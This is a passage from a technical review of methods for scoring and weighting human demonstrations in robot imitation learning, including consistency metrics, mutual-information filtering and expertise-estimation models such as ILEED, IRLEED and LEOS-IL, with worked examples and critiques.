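Sakr and colleagues prefer consistency partly because a single very good or very bad demonstration can distort an absolute score. But they measure consistency by the range, which is about the most sensitive measure of spread to a single outlier. If eight of nine demonstrations are identical and one goes badly, the range equals the full difference between the bad one and the rest, while the average moves by only a ninth of that difference.

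The range also depends on absolute quality. No path can be shorter than the most direct route, so a set with a very wide range of path lengths must contain at least one long path. In the button study, the average range of gripper path lengths was about six times as wide in the inconsistent group as in the consistent one, and this difference partly reflects each person's worst demonstration.

A set also contains no exact repetitions, because the nine demonstrations in a trial went to nine different buttons, some harder to reach than others. Everyone faced the same nine, so the choice of buttons can't explain why one person's range was wider than another's. But someone who sensibly took a detour only for the hardest button would look less consistent than someone who took the same detour every time. Each person pressed every button three times per session, so comparing presses of the same button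 would be a cleaner test of consistency.

The bottle study has a further problem. A run in which the robot failed to pick up the bottle scored zero. Otherwise, the score was

$$0.5\,(S_p+S_l)+0.5\cdot\frac{(1-J_n)+(1-A_n)+(1-O_n)}{3},$$

where $S_p$ and $S_l$ are each 0.5 for a successful pick-up and placement, and $J_n$, $A_n$ and $O_n$ are the jerk, acceleration and tilt of the learned movement, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three terms stand in for spilling. A sixth of the score therefore depends on low jerk and another sixth on low acceleration. A learner that copies a jerky person scores lower even if the bottle arrives in the right place, so the success measure partly repeats the motion scores that define the groups.

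Jerk and acceleration can't explain the whole result, because together they account for at most 0.33 of the score and the gap with TP-GMM was 0.54. A run that completes the task scores at least 0.5, so the average of 0.25 for inconsistent sets means that at most half of those runs completed it. The button score also shows a similar gap, and it has no smoothness term. But the diffusion model, trained on the same bottle demonstrations, had a gap of only 0.14 at the demonstrated positions, which jerk and acceleration could account for entirely. How much inconsistency lowers the score seems to depend heavily on the learner.

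These ranges can also miss variation that matters. Suppose a person fluently places the cup on the shelf ten times, five in the left-hand spot and five in the right-hand spot. If the spots are equally far away, every path length and jerk score is the same, and the person looks perfectly consistent. But a policy trained on these recordings with squared error stops halfway between the two spots. If one spot is farther away, the range widens, and choosing freely between them looks like a lack of skill. To tell these cases apart, a score has to compare the actions people took in similar states.

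### Varied states and varied actions

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, start from the way a cloned policy fails. A small error takes the robot to a state that no demonstration covered, where its next error is likely to be larger. They define good data as data that keeps the robot among the states its demonstrator visited, and prove a limit on how far it can drift:

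$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\pi},\rho_{E})\le\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_E(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The left side compares the states the policy $\pi$ visits with those the demonstrator $E$ visits. The right side adds up the differences between their actions in the states the robot reaches, over the $H$ steps of the task. The factor $H-t$ shrinks over time, so an early difference counts for more than a late one.

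Belkhale and colleagues recommend consistent actions in each state, because even a flexible policy needs many examples to learn varied actions in one state, and a dataset usually contains only a few. They don't recommend making the states themselves uniform, since a robot that has seen many starting positions and disturbances is less likely to end up in an unfamiliar state, provided the dataset has enough examples to cover them.

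They tested the difference with computer-scripted demonstrators on two tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and robomimic's Square task. In one condition, random noise pushed the robot after the script chose its action. The script then responded correctly from wherever the robot ended up, so the recordings contained correct recoveries. In the other, the noise altered the chosen action itself, so the recordings contained wrong actions. The team matched the noise levels so both conditions covered a similar spread of states.

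Pushing the robot around generally helped the policy, but on Square, performance began to fall once the pushes were large enough to leave the data too sparse. With many demonstrations, noise in the actions was only moderately worse than equivalent pushes, because the errors averaged out. With few demonstrations (50 for Square and 10 for the point task), it was much worse. By this account, a jagged correction after a cup slips is good data if the person would always make it in that position, even though a smoothness score would penalize it.

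Action consistency was harder to measure in human recordings. Belkhale and colleagues grouped nearby states in the robomimic data and measured how much the recorded actions varied within each group, a form of conditional action variance. The success rates below are percentages for their own cloned policies.

| Operators | Square: success | Square: action variance | Can: success | Can: action variance |
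|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 36 | 0.062 | 56 | 0.066 |
| Okay | 12 | 0.099 | 40 | 0.079 |
| Worse | 2 | 0.061 | 22 | 0.063 |

The "okay" operators varied more than the "better" ones, as expected. But the "worse" operators had the lowest variance on both tasks, and policies trained on their demonstrations were by far the least successful. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these operators used clearly different strategies, such as gripping different parts of the nut. They suspect that variance at a single time step does not capture such differences, which appear only over a longer stretch of movement.

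Another reason may be that the "worse" operators are slower. If each recorded action is a small displacement, someone who follows the same path at half speed records actions half as large, with a quarter of the variance, even if their directions are just as erratic. Pauses lower the variance further, because the actions recorded during them are nearly identical. A variance score that isn't corrected for speed can therefore make a slow, hesitant operator look more consistent than a brisk one.

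### Predictable actions that still depend on the state

Low variance is also easy to achieve by doing nothing. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose a score, DemInf, that guards against this. It uses the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An even choice between two options has one bit of entropy. $H(A\mid S)$ measures how unpredictable the action is when the state is known, and is low for a consistent demonstrator. $H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are over the whole dataset. A person who always did the same thing would reduce both terms to zero and gain nothing.

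Estimating this from 50 to 300 demonstrations takes several steps:

1. Two neural networks compress each state, and each short sequence of actions, into a few numbers, so that distances between them are meaningful.
2. For each recorded state–action pair $i$, the program finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, counting two pairs as close only if both their states and their actions are close.
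3. It counts how many states lie within that distance of the pair's state ($n_s$) and how many actions lie within that distance of its action ($n_a$).
4. Apart from constants, the pair's score is $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$, where $\psi$ is a function that behaves much like a logarithm.
5. A demonstration's score is the average over all its pairs, after the program has limited extreme values.

If people acted differently in similar states, the program has to search farther to find $k$ pairs that match in both state and action. The wider search also takes in many other states and actions, which lowers the score.

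Even for the "better" operators on Square, the score was lowest around the grasp, because it is hard to predict exactly when a person will close the gripper. Hejna and colleagues warn that filtering moment by moment would remove essential steps like this, so they average the scores over each demonstration and keep or drop it as a whole.

Hejna and colleagues argue for low $H(A\mid S)$ partly because it leaves a policy fewer separate kinds of action to fit, which suggests that DemInf would penalise a free choice between left and right. Whether it does depends on the rest of the task. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common states. In the first, everyone moves the cup forwards, and in the second, at the shelf, half go left and half go right. Then $H(A)$ is 1.5 bits, $H(A\mid S)$ is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. If everyone went left at the shelf, $H(A)$ would be 1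 bit, $H(A\mid S)$ would be 0 and the mutual information would still be 1 bit. The split adds as much variety as unpredictability, so DemInf would not penalise it here.

Now suppose that everyone moves the cup to the right in the first state, instead of forwards. With a split at the shelf, the mutual information is only 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit if everyone goes left. Calculated separately, the demonstrations that end on the left average 0.71 bits and those that end on the right average −0.08. A filter would drop everyone who chose the right-hand spot, only because moving right is also common earlier in the task. (These are exact values for a toy case, and DemInf's estimates would be noisier.)

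Pauses can raise a demonstration's DemInf score. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that an arm standing still for a long time is very predictable, and they recommend removing pauses before scoring and checking that every demonstration completes the task. The two-second pause above the shelf could therefore improve the DemInf score while making the demonstration rate worse by duration.

Filtering demonstrations by this score can improve the trained policy. On robomimic's Can task, policies trained from camera images did more than 10 per cent better with data filtered by DemInf than with all the data. On Square, DemInf was the only method tested that improved on using all the data. For two tasks on a real arm, an operator deliberately made half of the demonstrations bad. Training on the half DemInf scored highest worked better than training on a random half in both tasks. On the harder task,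 putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better still.

### Variation as freedom

In older work, Sylvain Calinon and colleagues treat variation between demonstrations as information about the task. The task probably constrains the movement where repeated demonstrations agree closely, and probably leaves the robot free to move differently where they vary. A person filling a cup may bring the jug over by many routes but always tips it directly above the rim. The variation in routes is a reason to let the robot choose its own, and filtering it out would make the task look stricter than it is.

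The TP-GMM learner that Sakr and colleagues used, which they take from a 2016 tutorial by Calinon, puts this idea into practice. It describes each demonstration from several viewpoints, for example relative to the bottle's starting position and relative to its destination. For each viewpoint $j$, it fits bell-shaped distributions with mean $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, then combines them by multiplication, which gives the position

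$$\hat\mu=\Big(\sum_j\Sigma_j^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\sum_j\Sigma_j^{-1}\mu_j .$$

A viewpoint from which the demonstrations agree therefore gets more weight. Suppose that, at the moment of grasping, the gripper position estimated from the bottle's viewpoint is 0 centimetres with a standard deviation of 1, and the position estimated from the destination's viewpoint is 30 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10. The combined position is 0.3 centimetres, almost exactly where the bottle is.

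This may also explain why inconsistent sets did so badly with this learner. A beginner who wobbles at the bottle widens the spread of the demonstrations there, and the formula treats a wide spread as room to vary, so the robot follows the bottle's position less closely when it matters most. The diffusion model has no such step, which fits with its much smaller gap. Sakr and colleagues did not test this explanation.

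Treating variation between demonstrations as a sign that the robot has freedom also causes a problem when the demonstrations place an object at either the left or the right of a shelf. A single bell-shaped curve fitted to those placements peaks between the two spots, as a squared-error average does. A wide spread can come from a range of acceptable positions, a few separate ones, or poor control, and its size alone doesn't show which. Sakr and colleagues accept that some variation is essential for a robot to cope with new situations, and suggest combining consistency with a measure of useful diversity.

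*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), by Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, compares each new demonstration with an existing policy. As Hejna and colleagues describe the method, a demonstration is compatible if it visits unfamiliar states, or if it visits familiar states and takes actions that are already likely under the policy. A demonstration that takes unlikely actions in familiar states is incompatible. To detect unfamiliar states, the method trains several copies of the policy and checks whether their predictions disagree.

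The method was meant for use during recording, when people can still adjust what they do. That makes sense for the shelf, where a team may want everyone to use the same spot. But the result depends on which demonstrations came first. If the early placements were all on the left, a fluent and acceptable placement on the right counts as incompatible.

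## Inferring expertise from disagreement between demonstrators

Repeatability scores compare one person's demonstrations with each other. Another method compares different people's demonstrations, using only a record of who gave each one. If five people do much the same thing in some situation and a sixth does something different every time, the sixth is probably the least skilled. Nobody has to grade the demonstrations or measure speed, pauses or jerk.

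### Error rates without an answer key

The idea comes from medical statistics, where several clinicians may disagree about the same fact about a patient, with no way to check who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, presented a model that treats the true answer as hidden and still estimates each observer's error rates. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the model assumes observers make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed.

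The simplest version, often called the one-coin model, gives each observer $i$ a single probability $p_i$ of being right. Two observers who answer a yes-or-no question agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)=\tfrac12(1+c_ic_j),\qquad c_i=2p_i-1 .$$

Suppose we know only that observers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of the questions, 1 and 3 on 58 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 56 per cent. Then $c_1c_2=0.48$, $c_1c_3=0.16$ and $c_2c_3=0.12$, so $c_1^2=0.48\times0.16/0.12=0.64$. If we take the positive root, $c_1=0.8$, then observer 1 is right 90 per cent of the time, and observers 2 and 3 are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time.

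But $c_1=-0.8$ solves the same equations. In that solution, the observers are right only 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time, and every true answer is the opposite of what it was in the first solution. The data fit both solutions equally well, so we have to assume that the observers are mostly right to choose between them. With only two observers, there is one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies, so we can't tell from the data who is better.

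When there are more than two possible answers, each observer's error rates form a table, called a confusion matrix, of the probability that the observer gives each answer for each true answer. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the usual way to fit these tables. A program finds the most probable true answers given the current error rates, then the most probable error rates given those answers, and repeats. The first step gives reliable observers more influence. Dawid and Skene called their version of this procedure "slow but sure". Researchers at that time did not understand under what conditions the data determines the error rates uniquely, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), though later work proved that it does in some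 cases, including a one-coin case.

### From answers to actions

In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), Beliaev, Shih and colleagues adapted this idea to imitation learning with a method called ILEED. They point out that robot demonstrations are harder to compare than labels. Many people can label the same image, but two demonstrators may never visit the same state, and each action affects which states come next. The best policy may also choose among several actions in a given state, so there may be no single right answer.

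ILEED estimates expertise separately for each person and state:

$$\rho(s,\omega_i)=\sigma\big(\langle f_\phi(s),\omega_i\rangle\big).$$

A neural network $f_\phi$ turns the state $s$ into a short list of numbers, its embedding, in which each number represents how much some skill matters in that state. Nobody defines the skills in advance. Demonstrator $i$ has a list $\omega_i$ of the same length, which represents how good they are at each skill. The program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the total to the demonstrator's expertise in that state, a value between 0 and 1. For example, someone with $\omega_i=(2,-1)$ has an expertise of 0.88 in a state with embedding $(1,0)$, which needs only the first skill, and 0.27 in a state with embedding $(0,1)$, which needs only the second.

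When there is a fixed set $\mathcal A$ of possible actions, ILEED models each demonstrator as a mixture of the best policy $\pi_\theta$ and random choice:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

A demonstrator with expertise 1 follows the best policy exactly, and one with expertise 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, the best policy is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and ILEED divides the variance of each Gaussian by the demonstrator's expertise, $\rho$. Less skilled demonstrators therefore aim at the same actions, but their actions vary more.

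Training adjusts the policy, the state embeddings and the demonstrators' skills together to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $\mathcal D_i$ contains the state–action pairs from demonstrator $i$. This makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the model. If every expertise value is 1, the method reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning.

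In the simplest continuous case, the policy is a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The loss then contains the term $\rho(a-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, which weights the squared error of each action $a$ by the demonstrator's expertise $\rho$. If each person has one expertise value, the best-fitting value is $\sigma^2$ divided by the average squared distance of their actions from $\mu$, up to a limit of 1. Below this limit, someone whose actions typically lie twice as far from $\mu$ as another person's gets a quarter of the weight. The weights are learned from the same data as the policy, unlike in methods that learn them from quality labels or rankings.

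### The 2022 results

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on robomimic's Square task and compared it with the published results for BC-RNN. The table gives percentage success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Operators | BC-RNN | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse + okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
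| Worse + better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay + better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

ILEED did at least as well in every row. Its gains averaged about seven points when both operators came from the same tier and about three when the tiers were mixed, which is odd for a method meant to tell strong operators from weak ones. Two operators in one tier can still differ, and results varied by several points between runs, so this is only weak evidence that something other than telling operators apart helped. One of the simulated tests, a grid world with moving obstacles, gave similar evidence. Its ten scripted demonstrators all had the same expertise of 0.99, but ILEED still earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.63 for behaviour cloning. A term for random actions seems to help even when the demonstrators are equally good.

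For the chess test, Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from an online database. They sorted the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. ILEED's expertise estimates rose with the ratings, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, though the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. ILEED did not take the ratings as input, but grouping players of similar strength made the task easier than ranking individuals.

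In both of these tests, each demonstrator had a single expertise value for all states, because varying it by state hadn't improved the results. Only one other simulation needed state-dependent expertise. In it, three scripted demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. With state-dependent expertise, ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator, 0.19 for ILEED with a single value per demonstrator and 0.10 for behaviour cloning. The method can therefore combine demonstrators' separate strengths if they seem to act at random where they are weak.

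### Two explanations for a 70/30 split

Suppose a skilled person places the cup on the left 70 per cent of the time and on the right 30 per cent of the time, and the recording contains just those two actions. ILEED's formula can explain this in two ways:

- The person has an expertise of 1, and the best policy really is to go left 70 per cent of the time.
- The person has an expertise of 0.4, and the best policy is always to go left. They go left on purpose 40 per cent of the time and choose at random for the other 60 per cent, half of which also lands on the left: $0.4+0.6/2=0.7$.

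Every expertise value $\rho$ between 0.4 and 1 also fits the recording, with a best policy that goes left with probability $0.5+0.2/\rho$. All of these explanations make the recording equally probable, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The choice affects what the robot should do, because the right-hand spot is a good alternative if the split is real but a mistake if the split comes from noise.

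Adding people doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose two others go left 60 and 55 per cent of the time. The three people's distances from an even split are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so their expertise values must be in the ratio 4:2:1. The values could be 1, 0.5 and 0.25 if the best policy goes left 70 per cent of the time, or 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 if it always goes left. The data is enough to rank the people by skill, but not to determine how skilled each one is or what the best policy does.

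ILEED can also mistake a fixed habit for random behavior. If one of two equally good demonstrators always goes left and the other always goes right, a 50/50 policy gives each placement a probability of 0.5, so one placement by each person has a probability of 0.25. A policy that always goes left, with the second person acting at random, gives $1\times0.5=0.5$. Because this fits better, ILEED would treat one of the demonstrators as random, and nothing in the data determines which one.

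This problem shrinks when there are more possible actions. With ten, a random chooser would pick the right-hand spot only a tenth of the time, so treating the second person as random gives a likelihood of $1\times0.1=0.1$, and the 50/50 policy fits better. Both people avoid the other eight actions, which is evidence that neither is acting at random.

With continuous actions, ILEED widens each Gaussian without moving it or changing how often the policy uses it, so a policy with one Gaussian for each spot can keep both. The width remains uncertain, because if everyone's movements vary by two centimetres, the task may allow that much variation or may need more precision than anyone showed.

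### When the lemma rules out the noise explanation

Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They prove that the true policy minimises the loss, but other policies may do so equally well. They then give a lemma with conditions under which the true policy is the only solution. It applies when the embedding of each state $s_0$ is a weighted sum of the embeddings of other states,

$$f_\phi(s_0)=\alpha_1f_\phi(s_1)+\dots+\alpha_rf_\phi(s_r),$$

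and no constants $C_0,\dots,C_r$ with $C_0\neq1$ satisfy the following equation for every demonstrator $i$:

$$\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_0)}{C_0}\right)=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\alpha_k\,\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_k)}{C_k}\right).$$

Each $C_k$ is the factor by which a rival explanation lowers everyone's expertise in state $s_k$. The noise explanation of the 70/30 split lowers expertise from 1 to 0.4, so $C_0=2.5$. If the state above the shelf needs the same skills as other states, lowering people's expertise there also affects the model's predictions for those other states. Each additional demonstrator adds an equation but no new constants, so a rival explanation is less likely to satisfy all the equations.

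An example from their appendix shows how this works with three possible actions. The table gives the percentage of the time each policy takes each action.

| State | Skills needed | Best policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 80, 10, 10 | 80, 10, 10 | 40, 30, 30 | 60, 20, 20 |
| B | Both | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 |
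| C | Second | 10, 10, 80 | 30, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 80 | 20, 20, 60 |

From state A alone, the best policy could be to take the first action every time, with expertise values of 0.7 and 0.1 for the two demonstrators, but state B rules this out. A random chooser would take the first action there a third of the time, but neither demonstrator ever takes it, so both must have an expertise of almost 1 in that state. State B needs both skills, and state C shows that demonstrator 1 is poor at the second. Demonstrator 1 must therefore be extremely good at the first skill to make up for it, so their expertise is also close to 1 in state A. The 80/10/10 split in state A and the even split in state B therefore reflect the best policy rather than random choices.

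For the cup, the equivalent clue would be a third spot, on the edge of the shelf, that everyone avoids. But the lemma also assumes that the true state embeddings are known, that every demonstrator may visit every state, and that people's mistakes follow ILEED's formula. In practice, the program learns the embeddings from the same demonstrations as the policy, so it can adjust its skill estimates to fit a wrong explanation.

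The lemma also doesn't cover the tests on human data. Using a single expertise value for each person is equivalent to giving all states the same embedding, and the equation then holds whenever all the constants are equal. On Square, this need not have harmed the policy, because scaling everyone's expertise by the same factor changes the width of the Gaussians but not their centres. The data still determines the relative weights, which could have been useful.

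### Separating preferences from carelessness

ILEED models every departure from the best policy as noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) adds a second explanation with a method called IRLEED. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, a score for states and actions that would make the observed behaviour sensible, and then finds a policy that earns a high reward.

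In IRLEED, all demonstrators share a true reward with parameters $\theta$, but demonstrator $i$ acts on a biased version, $\theta+\epsilon_i$, and chooses with precision $\beta_i$:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big).$$

$Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$. $\beta_i$ measures how carefully they choose, and when it is high they nearly always pick what looks best to them. Someone who always puts the cup on the right can therefore be modelled as having a bias towards that spot and a high $\beta_i$, whereas ILEED might have to treat them as random.

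During training, the program compares what each demonstrator did with what the model predicts they would do. It uses the difference to correct that person's bias. It also adds up everyone's differences, weighted by $\beta_i$, to correct the shared reward, so precise demonstrators have more influence on it.

But the extra flexibility makes the ambiguity worse. A 70/30 split requires only that the precision times the difference in reward between the two spots is about 0.85, so the person could be precise with a weak preference or careless with a strong one. The shared reward is even less certain, because the likelihood depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$. Any shared reward fits the data equally well if each person's bias $\epsilon_i$ makes up the difference. Beliaev and Pedarsani recognise that the shared reward could be zero, with a separate reward for each person, and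 say they can't guarantee recovering the true shared reward.

In practice, IRLEED penalises large biases. This pulls the shared reward towards what the demonstrators have in common, which works well if their biases cancel out. They tended to cancel in the grid-world experiments because the program drew them at random from a distribution centred on zero. IRLEED's policies there did 30.3 per cent better on average than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning. But if most real demonstrators favoured the left-hand spot only because they were used to working from that side, the shared reward would probably include their habit.

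The simulated tests support modelling bias separately. In a spacecraft-landing game, three precise but biased demonstrators provided the data. Without further practice in the game, ILEED's policy earned 0.85 times the best demonstrator's score, and IRLEED's earned 1.14 times.

The one experiment with human data shows that a recording problem can easily look like a lack of skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program playing two Atari games with recordings of human players. The humans scored higher on average, but their recordings came from web-browser screenshots with different colours and timing, and every method did badly when trained on those alone. On the combined data, IRLEED beat ILEED in both games, by 910 points to 802 in *Space Invaders* and by 9,336 to 5,511 in *Qbert*. Any "expertise" estimated from such data partly reflects the recording equipment, as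 the smoothness scores did with joysticks.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Random choice is also a poor model of human error. A beginner who always grips a nut by the wrong side makes the same mistake each time. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, therefore assume that there is one good policy and one unknown bad policy, and that each demonstrator produces a mixture of the two. Demonstrator $i$'s expertise, $\alpha_i$, is the share of their state–action pairs that come from the good policy. The method, LEOS-IL, estimates these shares along with a score for each pair, which is the probability that it is good:

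1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. A formula connects this prediction to the pair's score, so the same training produces both.
3. Label each pair as good if its score is above 0.5, and set each person's expertise to the share of their pairs with that label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If everyone's expertise ends up almost the same, start again with new random values.
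5. Ask an expert to check five labels, and reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong.

To see why the second step works, suppose two people with expertise 0.9 and 0.1 provide equal amounts of data. A good pair has a 90 per cent chance of coming from the first person, and a bad pair has a 10 per cent chance. Knowing who probably produced a pair therefore gives information about its quality, which it would not do if both people had the same expertise.

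The network can separate two kinds of behaviour without any indication of which is good, which is the same mirror-image problem as with the three observers. The expert's checks deal with this problem. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, one check worked about as well as five. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) deals with the same problem in labelling by excluding adversarial raters.

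Pan and colleagues then let a robot practise with the scores as its reward, and update the scores as the robot learns. They tested this on simulated walking, running and swimming robots, with six artificial demonstrators that mixed actions from a fully trained policy and a partly trained one. When the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error in the estimates was below 0.004 on every robot.

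The estimates were much worse when all six demonstrators were poor, with true expertise between 0.05 and 0.15. For a two-legged walking robot, the estimates ranged from 0.179 to 0.287, so even the lowest was above the best demonstrator's true value. Only 43 per cent of the pairs the method labelled good were actually good. The method still ranked the six demonstrators correctly, much as the 70/30 example preserved the 4:2:1 ratio but left the absolute level unknown.

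Practice largely corrected the labels and raised that 43 per cent to 92. But in each round the program kept a fixed share of the pairs as good examples, and Pan and colleagues set that share to match the true one, which a real team wouldn't know. On the four-legged robot with poor demonstrators, keeping the correct 10 per cent gave an average reward of 5,932, while keeping 20 per cent gave 1,757. Keeping only 5 per cent did almost no harm, so it is safer to guess too low than too high.

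LEOS-IL also scored far higher than ILEED on all four robots in the main comparison, but it practised in the simulator and ILEED didn't. None of the demonstrators were human, and the tests had only one good policy. If three people always put the cup on the left and three always put it on the right, the cup's position would be the best clue to who was demonstrating. The network could then label one position as good and the other as bad. Asking the expert might not help, because the expert would approve of both.

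### What timing could add

Demonstrators' speed affects these three methods, even though none of them uses duration or pauses as evidence of skill. ILEED's loss counts every recorded state-action pair equally, so slower demonstrators have more influence on the shared policy. In an equal mix of "worse" and "better" demonstrations of Square, about two-thirds of the pairs come from the "worse" operators. Slower demonstrators also record smaller movements at each step, which can look like disagreement with the others.

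*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) adds time to a model of this kind. It combines each worker's confusion matrix with the time they spend on a task, and estimates the true answers, the workers' reliability and each task's duration together. In its data, the relationship between time and quality varied from task to task, so a rule that faster is always better would have been wrong.

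A version for demonstrations could help interpret the 70/30 split by using pauses, which counts of left and right placements don't record. Suppose people pause above the shelf on 80 per cent of attempts when both spots are acceptable, and on 30 per cent when only one is. If someone pauses on eight attempts out of ten, the odds that both spots are acceptable, rather than only one, increase about 200-fold, because $(0.8/0.3)^8\times(0.2/0.7)^2\approx209$.

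The model would have to learn those percentages and account for how often each person pauses elsewhere. A pause at the shelf gives little information if the person stops before every movement, but more if the person is usually quick, especially if other people pause there too. If the model instead assumed that pauses come from a lack of skill, the same eight pauses would favour the explanation with an expertise of 0.4, and the robot would learn to use only the left-hand spot.

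## Turning a score into a weight or a filter

A score affects the robot only if it changes which recordings train the policy, or how much each one counts. The bluntest way to do this is to rank the demonstrations and discard the worst. Sojib and colleagues write the rule as

$$\mathcal D_\rho=\{\tau_i\in\mathcal D : W_i\le q_{1-\rho}(W)\},$$

where $W_i$ is the score of demonstration $\tau_i$ (higher is worse), $\rho$ is the share to discard, and $q_{1-\rho}(W)$ is the score that separates the part to keep from the part to drop. The rule is relative. With $\rho=0.5$ it drops half of the demonstrations even if all of them are good, and keeps half even if all of them are bad.

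A softer option multiplies each demonstration's loss by a weight. Kulkarni and colleagues use

$$w(\tau)=e^{-\lambda q(\tau)},$$

where $q$ measures how unsmooth the demonstration is, for example by its rank from 0 (smoothest) to 1. They set $\lambda$ so that a demonstration near the smooth end, at the 10th percentile of $q$, counts ten times as much as one at the 90th. With ranks this gives $\lambda=2.876$, and the least smooth demonstration counts about an eighteenth as much as the smoothest. No demonstration disappears, so a mistake in the score costs less than it would under a filter. But ranks exaggerate small differences, and the eighteenfold gap remains even if all the demonstrations are almost equally smooth.

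Large training sets combine many smaller datasets, and a team can also weight those. *Re-Mix* (2024) trains a policy on the mixture and tracks each dataset's excess loss $\Delta L_i$, which is how much worse the policy predicts its actions than a reference policy does. It then raises the share $\alpha_i$ of datasets with a high excess loss. The core of the update is

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\eta\Delta L_i}}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{\eta\Delta L_j}},$$

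where $\eta$ sets the step size. The final policy trains on the average shares. This gives more weight to data that the policy predicts poorly, whereas a fluency weight usually does the opposite. The reference is there to subtract the loss that no policy could avoid. *ProMix* (2026), a cheaper variant, reports that without it the weight drifts towards the datasets with the highest absolute loss, typically the noisiest. *ProMix* reached 76.2 per cent success, against 74.8 for *Re-Mix* (the error margins overlap) and 68.4 for equal shares.

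Kulkarni and colleagues added their smoothness weights to *Re-Mix*, so that smoother demonstrations counted for more in each dataset's excess loss. Each dataset's share of the resulting mixture had a rank correlation of at least 0.89 with its original share, which they take as evidence that smoothness recovers information about dataset quality. But both sets of shares come from the same procedure and would have matched perfectly if all the smoothness weights had been equal, so the correlation mostly shows that the weights changed the ranking little. The sizes of the shares did change. With TED weights, one dataset fell from 82.6 to 66.5 per cent of the mixture. The comparison doesn't include policies trained on these mixtures.

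The last option applies to retrieval, in which a robot has a few demonstrations of a new task and a program searches a large pool for similar segments to add. Kulkarni and colleagues took the 400 most similar segments for each query, ranked them by smoothness, and kept 200 in total.

### From a whole person to a single time step

Weights can apply to units of very different sizes, the largest being a person. *Automatic weight learning for multiple data sources when learning from demonstration* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2009) weights each data source, such as one of several teachers, by its observed reliability. It found that these weights improved the policy in a simulated robot task. A weight per person draws on many recordings, so one bad run hardly affects it, but a low weight also reduces the influence of that person's best demonstrations.

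A weight per demonstration avoids that, and most fluency methods use it. It assumes that quality is about the same throughout a demonstration. The person who pauses above the shelf may have carried the cup there perfectly, and a filter on whole demonstrations throws out the carrying along with the pause. A filter on segments could keep the carrying. A filter on time steps could remove only the forty nearly identical examples of standing still and keep the placement that followed. However, smaller units provide less evidence for each score and make it easier to cut an essential step such as a grasp.

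A demonstration's length also affects its influence, because longer demonstrations contribute more steps to the loss. On Square, weighting a typical "worse" demonstration at 0.52 only reduces its influence to that of a "better" one at full weight.

### The argument from variance

Kulkarni and colleagues base their case for filtering on a standard identity. If $\mu^*(s)$ is the average action that demonstrators take in state $s$, the expected squared error of any policy is

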